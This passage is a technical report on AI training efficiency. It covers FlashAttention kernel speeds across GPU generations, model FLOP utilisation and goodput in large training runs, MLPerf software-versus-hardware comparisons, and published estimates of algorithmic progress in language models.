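Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of attention on an A100 for a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Moving 40.3 gigabytes alone takes 27 milliseconds at 1.5 trillion bytes a second, the lower end of the A100's memory bandwidth range.

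Reducing arithmetic doesn't necessarily speed up training as much as FlashAttention does. In one set of tests on long inputs, Reformer, which approximates attention with fewer operations, trained 1.3 times as fast as the standard version, while FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly, trained 2.4 times as fast.

The gains from this source are also limited. If d is the length of a query and M the number of values that fit in on-chip memory, FlashAttention's memory traffic is proportional to d² ÷ M times the number of scores. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 values, that product is about a twelfth of the number of scores. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for every memory size.

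### Four versions on three chips

The speeds in the table are the best reported for the attention kernel, in trillions of FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The last column refers to whole training runs.

| Version | Chip | Peak speed | Attention speed | Share of peak | Whole-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | about 125 | 25–40% | 1.15 to 3.5 times, depending on the baseline |
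| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 50–73% | 1.04 to 1.29 times over version 1 |
| 2 | H100 | 989 | 335 | about 35% | not reported |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | up to 75% | not reported |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | up to 71% | not reported |

The speedup from version 1 also depends heavily on the baseline. A small GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with the widely used Hugging Face software, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention trained BERT only 15% faster than Nvidia's record-setting program, in 17.4 minutes instead of 20.0, and the error ranges of the two times overlap. The BERT test used texts of 512 tokens, and attention takes up less of the work at that length than it does with longer texts.

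*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) made better use of the A100's parallel hardware. The chip has 108 processing units, and version 1 gave each attention head of each text to one unit, so a single long text with 16 heads kept only 16 units busy. Version 2 split each text among units as well. It also removed some of the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, because each such operation takes 16 times as long as one on the tensor cores. Attention ran about twice as fast as with version 1.

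FlashAttention-2 used a much smaller share of the H100's peak speed than of the A100's. The H100's peak is 3.2 times as high, but the program ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it. The second ratio is rough because the H100 measurement covers the forward and backward passes, while the A100 measurement covers only the forward pass. Tri Dao, who developed FlashAttention-2, expected that using the H100's new instructions would speed it up by another factor of 1.5 to 2.

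FlashAttention-3 runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass. The H100's tensor cores can multiply matrices while other circuits do something else, and Shah and colleagues used this to run the softmax during the multiplications. With 128 numbers per query, the softmax's exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications, so a kernel that did the two in turn could reach at most 67% of peak speed. In version 3, two groups of threads alternate, with one computing exponentials while the other uses the tensor cores.

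In one test, turning off either this overlap within each group or the separation of data loading from arithmetic reduced speed from 661 trillion FLOP/s to between 570 and 582 trillion. Both speeds are still far above FlashAttention-2's 335 trillion, so much of the gain probably came from using the instructions Nvidia had designed for the H100.

Those instructions don't exist on Blackwell, so version 3 cannot run on a B200. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) also addresses a new problem. The B200's tensor cores do twice as much per clock cycle as the H100's, but its circuits for exponentials and its on-chip memory are no faster per cycle. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications take 1,024 cycles instead of 2,048, while the exponentials still take 1,024. If the chip did one after the other, doubling tensor speed would cut the total from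 3,072 to 2,048 cycles, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

Version 4 computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic circuits, using a polynomial whose error disappears when the result is rounded to BF16. It also skips rescaling in the running softmax unless the factor exceeds 256. In the example with four scores, the factor was 4, so version 4 would keep m at 3 and end with 222.5 ÷ 7.25, which gives the same result of 30.7.

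In the backward pass, on-chip memory is the bottleneck. A block takes 3,328 cycles of memory traffic but only 2,560 of matrix multiplication, which limits the tensor cores to 77% of their peak. Zadouri and colleagues reduced the traffic to 2,688 cycles by letting pairs of processing units share data, which raises the limit to 95%. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) finds FlashAttention-4 faster than a simulated adaptation of FlashAttention-3, which doesn't itself run on Blackwell.

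### From a faster kernel to a faster run

A kernel speed-up applies only to the time the run spends in that kernel. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

> whole-run speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original running time spent in the kernel and s is the kernel's speed-up. Dao measured training speed for a model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s. Version 2 raised it from 189 to 205 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with texts of about 2,000 tokens, a speed-up of 1.08 times, and from 175 to 225 with texts of about 8,000, a speed-up of 1.29 times. If attention itself became twice as fast, f was about 16% for the shorter texts and 44% for the longer ones. Infinitely fast attention would then have sped up the two runs by only 1.19 and 1.8 times.

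The highest of these speeds is 72% of the A100's peak, based on a formula from Dao that includes attention between all pairs of tokens. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier ones, which requires about half as many scores, and Dao notes that one could argue for halving the attention count. For a model with 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per token, the usual shape at this size, halving it would lower utilisation to about 60%.

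Versions 3 and 4 came with kernel benchmarks but no timed training runs. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much version 3 would speed up a whole run. Suppose that moving the 2.7-billion-parameter model to H100s with version 2 made attention 1.5 times as fast and everything else 3.2 times as fast. Attention would then take 46% of the training time for the longer texts and 16% for the shorter ones. An attention kernel 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 would speed up the whole run by 18 to 30% for the longer texts and 6 to 9% for the shorter ones.

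A faster attention kernel helps most when training on long texts, and it helps larger models less at the same text length. In Dao's formula, the ratio of attention arithmetic to weight arithmetic is roughly text length ÷ (6 × width), where width is how many numbers represent a token between layers. At a width of 12,288, attention adds 3% to the operations with 2,048 tokens and 44% with 32,768.

Developers can also use the time saved to train on longer texts, which can improve the model. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for Megatron-LM on texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 17.5 with the longer texts and 18.2 with the shorter ones. The lower perplexity counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, not utilisation.

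### Recovering lost utilisation

From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, the best attention speed rose 7.0-fold, while the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold. The highest share of peak speed reached was 73% with version 2, 75% with version 3 and 71% with version 4. Versions 3 and 4 therefore prevented a larger loss of utilisation on the new chips, but added nothing to growth beyond the increase in peak speed. Versions 1 and 2 raised utilisation on a chip that was already in use. Version 2 runs 3 to 10 times as fast as standard attention on the A100, a gain that cannot be repeated on the same scale.

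The H100 and version 3 together made attention about 3.2 times faster, which only matches the chip's rise in peak speed. Multiplying that rise by version 3's twofold speed-up would give a 6.4-fold gain, but the speed-up only made up for the drop in utilisation. Without new kernels, developers would have got only the 1.5-fold gain. Most of the H100's benefit for attention therefore depended on software that Shah and colleagues published in 2024, two years after the chip.

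Developers who used other software may have lost less in the meantime. Nvidia's kernel library, cuDNN, already had attention kernels for the H100, although FlashAttention-3 was faster on texts of 1,000 tokens or more. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the cuDNN release it was first compared with, and Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques and reached similar speeds. The delay was also shorter than the publication dates suggest, because the first code came out eight months before the post on *FlashAttention-4*.

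Chip designers can also remove some of these bottlenecks. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which makes FlashAttention-4's polynomial approximation of them less useful.

Attention software has little room left to improve on the B200. Going from 71% of peak to 100% would make it only 1.4 times faster, and the practical limit is lower. *AVO* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for better programs, describes FlashAttention version 4 as already highly optimised. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat it by 7.3% on average. For the kind of attention that language models use, their forward pass was 1.5% slower and their backward pass 8% faster. Since the backward pass does 2.5 times as much arithmetic, the combined gain is about 5%.

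Version 4 may also make later kernels quicker to develop. Its developers wrote it in a Python-based language, and a kernel that took 55 seconds to compile in version 3 now takes 2.5 seconds. Zadouri and colleagues report that programmers with only a few months of GPU experience have extended it. If this means kernels for the next chip arrive sooner, that chip will spend less time at low utilisation, but its maximum utilisation will stay the same.

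## How much of their chips' peak speed large training runs use

Published figures for large language models show training runs using about 20% to 50% of their chips' peak speed. The best attention kernels reach more than 70%, but whole runs achieve much less because they also include slower operations and require coordination across thousands of chips.

### Model FLOP utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares the operations a model needs with the operations its chips could have done in the same time:

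> MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts FLOP per token as 6 × parameters, plus 12 × layers × width × text length for attention. The method comes from Google's 2022 paper on the language model PaLM.

Meta's LLaMA 65B, a language model from 2023, had 65 billion parameters. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Its MFU follows in three steps:

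1. The model needed 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, leaving out attention.
2. In 21 days, or 1.81 million seconds, the chips could have done 2,048 × 312 trillion × 1.81 million = 1.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 47%.

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 4% to the operations, which raises MFU to 49%.

Many runs do more arithmetic than MFU counts. Chips often lack the memory to keep every intermediate result of the forward pass, so the software discards some and recomputes them during the backward pass. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes these repeated operations. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling training systems, gives PaLM's hardware utilisation as 57.8% and its MFU as 46.2%, so the chips did 25% more operations than the model needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would have added 33%. Recomputation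 should explain the whole gap, because time spent waiting for data lowers both figures by the same proportion, though *MLSYSIM* attributes part of the gap to communication between groups of chips.

A third measure, the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, can stay high while MFU drops if a chip spends its time moving data rather than calculating, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

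### Goodput

Goodput is the share of time in which a run makes progress. A run with an MFU of 40% while working and a goodput of 90% averages 36% of its chips' peak speed over the whole period. Published MFU figures often cover only the working time, so they can leave out large losses.

Most of the lost time comes from failures. The chips in a run depend on one another's results at every step, so "if any one chip fails, computation stops", as Google's Amin Vahdat said in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*. The operators then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeat the work done since it was saved.

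*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or one every 2.8 hours. If each interruption stopped training for 15 minutes, the run lost 9% of its time. Meta's earlier training run for OPT-175B, on 992 A100s, lost 56% of its time to failures, so it would have finished 2.3 times as fast without them.

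Larger clusters fail more often. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would stop every 17 minutes, and operators would have to recover much faster to keep goodput constant.

Google designed the TPU 8t for a goodput of more than 97%, which is a target rather than a measured result. Vahdat writes that the system detects faulty links between chips and routes data around them without stopping the job, and that optical switches reconfigure the hardware after a failure without human help. Raising goodput from 90% to 97% would increase effective compute by 8%, and eliminating the remaining losses would add at most another 3%.

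A run can also be slow without stopping. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on Nvidia B300 chips that averaged an MFU of 18%, compared with 21% at a steady pace, because each restart began with a slow warm-up. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task, the training chips may have to wait for other chips to generate those attempts. Google reports that its training chips waited less than 3% of the time in a recent reinforcement learning benchmark.

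### Published figures

The last column of the table is 1 ÷ MFU, the largest speed-up that better utilisation could bring.

| Model | Year | Chips | MFU | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100 | about 20% | 5.1× |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 2.2× |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49% | 2.0× |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6× |
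| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | about 35% | 2.9× |
| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% | 4.8× |

The GPT-3 figure uses the estimated training time of 14.8 days. The DeepSeek-V3 figure uses the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for pre-training, and excludes the computation for attention. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Utilisation was 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so utilisation was about 17% of that peak.

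A run that uses 40% of its chips' peak speed could become at most 2.5 times as fast in theory, and about twice as fast in practice. Beam has more room to improve, because doubling its steady MFU to 42% would only bring it level with Llama 3.

Utilisation rose 2.4-fold from GPT-3 to PaLM. It could not rise that much again, because that would take it to 109%, and no later model in the table is much above PaLM. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines assumed a utilisation of one third, near the middle of the range.

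The table may not represent best current practice, because developers of the most capable commercial models rarely publish their MFU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists 40 to 50% for GPT-4 on more than 10,000 H100s, but marks this as an estimate. The estimate is doubtful because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before H100s were widely available.

### Dividing a model among chips

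Large models do not fit on one chip. Common 16-bit training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 405 billion parameters needs 6.5 terabytes, the memory of 81 H100s, before it has processed any text. Developers divide the work among chips in several ways at once, and each causes a different kind of delay.

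In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different texts. After every step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the chips can send that layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers. If sending takes less time than computing, it adds little to the training time. A common variant saves memory by storing only part of the weights on each chip and collecting the rest when a layer needs them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports a 10 to 15% overhead from that communication on 64 GPUs.

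Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips combine their partial results several times per layer. The delay is hard to hide because the next calculation depends on the combined result. Developers therefore usually keep a tensor-parallel group within one server or rack, where links are fastest. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* notes that Nvidia's fast links connect up to 72 GPUs in a rack, while AMD's connect up to eight.

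Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive set of layers, called a stage. Only the results at the boundary between two stages have to travel, so slower links are sufficient. But the last stage has nothing to do until the first texts reach it, and the early stages wait for the backward pass to return. To shorten these waits, the software divides the texts for each step into small portions and sends them through one after another:

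> idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (portions + stages − 1)

With 16 stages, the chips are idle 48% of the time if there are 16 portions and 19% of the time if there are 64. The formula assumes all stages take equally long. If one is slower, the others wait for it at every portion. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0*, Nvidia evened out the stages in its 2026 benchmark entries to reduce idle time.

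Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many sub-networks called experts. A small network, the router, chooses a few experts for each token. Placing the experts on different chips saves memory, but each token must travel to its experts and back in every such layer. If one expert receives twice as many tokens as average, the other chips wait for its chip to finish. NVIDIA describes software that balances these exchanges so that they finish while the chips are still calculating.

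Meta combined three of these methods for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta split each layer across 8 chips and divided the model into 16 stages, so one copy occupied 128 chips, and it ran 128 copies. Training speed also depends on the physical position of the chips. Assigning servers at random in a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, because too much traffic passes through the same network links.

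### Why newer runs can have lower utilisation

Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic with each weight they load. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert processes one token in 32. With 16-bit weights, an H100 running a conventional model must process about 295 tokens at once before the arithmetic takes as long as loading the weights from memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 9,400 tokens for each expert to receive that many. Expert parallelism can gather these tokens from different chips, but this sends more data over the network.

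Communication also takes more time relative to arithmetic in these models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 18 times less arithmetic per token than a conventional model of the same size. The chips still have to store and update all the parameters, however. Developers accept the lower MFU because the model reaches a given performance with fewer operations. In the identity for effective compute, utilisation falls but algorithmic efficiency rises by more.

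FP8 doubles the peak speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up the network between chips. How much this lowers MFU depends on which peak the developer divides by. In a 2024 benchmark, H100s using FP8 kernels trained GPT-3 at 904 trillion FLOP/s each, which is 91% of the 16-bit peak but 46% of the FP8 peak. Hu divides by the 16-bit peak even for his FP4 runs and calls the result "BF16 MFU", so his figure measures training speed rather than the share of the FP4 peak in use.

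Moving to faster chips can also lower MFU even when each chip does more work. Beam's 21% works out to about 470 trillion FLOP/s per B300, and Llama 3's 38 to 43% to 375 to 425 trillion per H100. Each of Beam's chips therefore did more useful arithmetic per second, at about half the utilisation. Whether it also did more per dollar depends on what the B300s cost.

In larger clusters, each chip has less work to do between exchanges of data. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains by data parallelism, and each chip processes 16,384 tokens per step at 400 trillion FLOP/s. The arithmetic takes 2 seconds. Averaging 16 gigabytes of gradients requires each chip to send about 32 gigabytes, which takes 0.64 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, so the chip can send the data while it calculates. If the developer uses four times as many chips for the same total amount of text per step, the arithmetic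 takes 0.49 seconds but sending the gradients still takes 0.64, so each chip is idle at least 23% of the time.

The developer could process more text per step instead, but beyond a certain amount, adding text to a step improves the model little. Meta kept the amount of text per step constant when it moved Llama 3 from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

### Software against new chips in MLPerf

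Training runs are hard to compare by MFU because they differ in model, number format and cluster size. MLPerf Training removes some of these differences. It times how long vendors' systems take to train models to a fixed quality target, and in its Closed division all entrants train the same reference model. A number format that makes the model learn more slowly therefore increases the measured time, though it would not change MFU.

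Entries that use the same chip in successive rounds show how much software contributed, and entries that use the next chip show the gain from hardware. The table compares the two for three language models.

| Model | Same chip, newer software | Next chip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 512 H100s, June 2023 to November 2024: 1.3× | B200 over H100: 2.0× per chip |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 512 GB200s, June to November 2025: 1.45× | GB300 over GB200, 512 chips each: 1.3× |
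| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300s, June to November 2026: 1.3× | Rubin over GB300, 1,024 chips each: 1.9× |

Most of the software gain on the H100 came in the first year. GPT-3 training was 27% faster after one year and about 30% faster after 17 months. NVIDIA attributes the first year's gain to better FP8 and attention kernels, more overlap between arithmetic and communication, and shifting electrical power from the chip's cache to its arithmetic units, which alone brought 4%. If the whole 27% was a rise in speed per chip, utilisation rose from 36% to 46% of the FP8 peak, leaving room for at most a further 2.2-fold speedup per chip.

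NVIDIA compared the B200 with the H100 by dividing the results of 64 B200s and 256 H100s by the number of chips. This favours the B200 because smaller clusters lose less time to communication, although its larger memory allowed it to run the model on so few chips. In a fine-tuning test with eight chips of each type, the B200 was 2.2 times as fast as the H100.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the software gain includes the effect of moving from FP8 to FP4. FP4 doubles the GB200's peak speed, but the run became only 1.45 times as fast, even with other software improvements, so the share of peak speed it used fell by more than a quarter. NVIDIA advertises that the GB300 trains this model 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 did one round earlier. Most of that gain came from software and FP4, since the GB300 was only 1.3 times as fast as the GB200 in the same round.

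The time to complete the DeepSeek-V3 test on 8,192 GB300s fell from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes between the two rounds of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and its report on the previous round. Different companies may have submitted the two results, so some of the gain could come from a better network. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, cut the time on 1,024 chips from 8.03 to 4.14 minutes. This was Rubin's best result among the seven tests, on which NVIDIA (2026) reports speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the GB300, with a median of 1.5.

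Software contributed between a quarter and a third of the combined improvement for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added. It contributed more than half for Llama 3.1, where the next chip was only an upgrade within the same generation.

As with FlashAttention, new chips tend to start with lower utilisation. The B200's peak speed is 2.3 times the H100's, but it trained GPT-3 only twice as fast as an H100 running mature software. The GB300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the GB200's, according to NVIDIA, but its measured speed was only 1.3 times as high. In both cases, the new chip's utilisation was about 12% lower than the old one's, so part of each later software gain only recovers that loss.

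MLPerf results also show how utilisation declines as clusters grow. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips kept about 97% of the speed per chip. Losses are greater in larger clusters. A table in IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* gives Google's times for DeepSeek-V3 as 5.03 minutes on 2,048 Ironwood chips, 2.62 on 4,096 and 1.70 on 8,192. Speed per chip was therefore 96% of the 2,048-chip level on 4,096 chips and 74% on 8,192. Nvidia's GB300 kept 66% of its speed per chip when going from 1,024 to 8,192 chips. Some of this loss is probably not due to idle chips, because larger clusters tend to process more text per step and the model then needs more text in total to reach the target.

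At 8,192 chips, the GB300 finished only 10% sooner than Ironwood. But a developer can't infer the speed of an ordinary training run from either result, because vendors choose which tests to enter and tune their software for those particular models, while a developer's own model changes often and may be new. Nvidia reached 904 trillion FLOP/s with GPT-3, more than twice what Meta got from the same type of chip with Llama 3, and the use of FP8 accounts for at most a factor of two.

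The tests are also far shorter than real runs. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind MLPerf, says one of its newer tests covers only a "representative sliver" of training. At Llama 3's failure rate, a ten-minute test on 16,384 chips would have a 6% chance of being interrupted, so readers can infer almost nothing about goodput from the results.

Even entries that use the same chip can differ in speed. In the latest round, the DeepSeek-V3 test took 16.12 minutes on 256 Rubin chips in Nvidia's entry and 17.65 minutes on the same number in the entry from CoreWeave, a cloud company.

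Comparing systems with the same number of chips does not hold cost fixed. *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, from Nvidia, attributes part of the GB300's lead over the GB200 to a higher power limit, which raises electricity use. Nvidia calculates that the GB200 trained Llama 3.1 405B 3.2 times as fast as the H100 but delivered only 1.9 times as much training per dollar at public rental prices. MLCommons has not verified the dollar figure. The two ratios imply that a GB200 cost about 1.7 times as much to rent as an H100, which offset almost half of the speed-up.

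## Training algorithms that need fewer operations

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and comparing how many operations training methods from different years need to reach it. This comparison leaves out faster kernels such as FlashAttention.

### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their fixed level. The correct label was among AlexNet's top five predictions for 79.1% of test images. They retrained later networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach the same accuracy.

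EfficientNet, the 2019 network that achieved their 44-fold gain, made 22 times fewer passes over the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, made 11 times fewer passes, but each took 2.6 times as many operations, so its total gain was only 4.3-fold. A 44-fold gain in seven years means the operations needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law gives an 11-fold gain over the same period. Ajeya Cotra used the 2020 estimate in her forecast of AI timelines.

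The figure of 44 depends on several choices. Hernandez and Brown adjusted how quickly the training software shrinks its corrections, which often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training data instead of 90, at almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithmic progress look small. They might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement then appears to come from algorithms. Progress also differs between tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years.

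### Estimates for language models

Retraining many large language models would cost too much, so most estimates rely on published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token becomes more valuable every year:

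> loss = A ÷ (N × e^(g × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h × t))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year.

The compute needed to reach a given loss was estimated to halve about every eight months, a reduction of about 3× a year. The original 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval based on updated data, from 1.5× to 64× a year.

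The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If those with better methods also tend to have larger budgets, fitting the formula can attribute gains from algorithms to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured broader capabilities. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models and related the scores to training compute:

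> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

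Small differences in k change this result a lot. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a gain of 20×. With statistical error included, the gain could be anywhere from 1× to 50× a year. The researchers estimated k from only 12 models and could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the earlier families.

### Catching up is easier than leading

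A third method measures how quickly other developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) draws a trend line for each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, using only the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60× a year.

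Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about 7.5 months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. This is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year.

The rates for individual levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results depended heavily on inefficient early models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44× but left the median at 16×. Based on this and other evidence, MIRI's post estimates 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to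 200×.

Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from existing models. In distillation, for example, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed for its own training.

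The fourth factor in the identity for effective compute requires an estimate of how much compute the base year's methods would have needed to match today's best models. Nobody has trained models that capable with those methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Multiplying a developer's compute by MIRI's catch-up rate would overstate growth at the frontier if distillation explains much of that rate.

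The estimates also cover different kinds of training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure includes only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's also reflects post-training, which teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions or solve problems. Some recent models generate long chains of reasoning before answering, which improves their scores but uses more compute at inference. Counting only training compute makes these models look more efficient than they are overall.

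Similar estimates don't necessarily confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources whose figures imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. They are Ho and colleagues' pre-training estimate, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on inference prices.

### How much comes from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's training methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which Epoch AI finds hard to explain by changes in network design. Better training data is probably part of the explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice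 questions. Such data improves benchmark scores, but Llama 2 may still answer questions about obscure forum posts better.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of data and model recipes separately. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. With the newest data and recipe together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year.

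This is well below the earlier estimates, but the experiment leaves out post-training, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and improvements that only help in larger runs. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to help large models less, because these have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too. Most of the collections are selections from the same web crawl, so developers can't improve them indefinitely by filtering.

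| Estimate | Period | Performance measure | Reduction in compute per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy at recognising images | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16–60× | 2–200× |
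| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | recent years | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Patel and Han's narrow range accounts for noise in their experiment but not for uncertainty about whether the result would hold for frontier models. The experiment does show that, at small scale, algorithms and data can improve much more slowly than the observational estimates suggest.

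### Taking the improvements apart

Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain for language models from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain one improvement at a time. They trained small Transformers with individual components replaced by older versions, a method called ablation. The changes they tested included those in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, and in the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter updates.

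Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The baseline was an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. Moving from the LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raise the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

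To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, with at most 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each type achieved with a given amount of compute, C:

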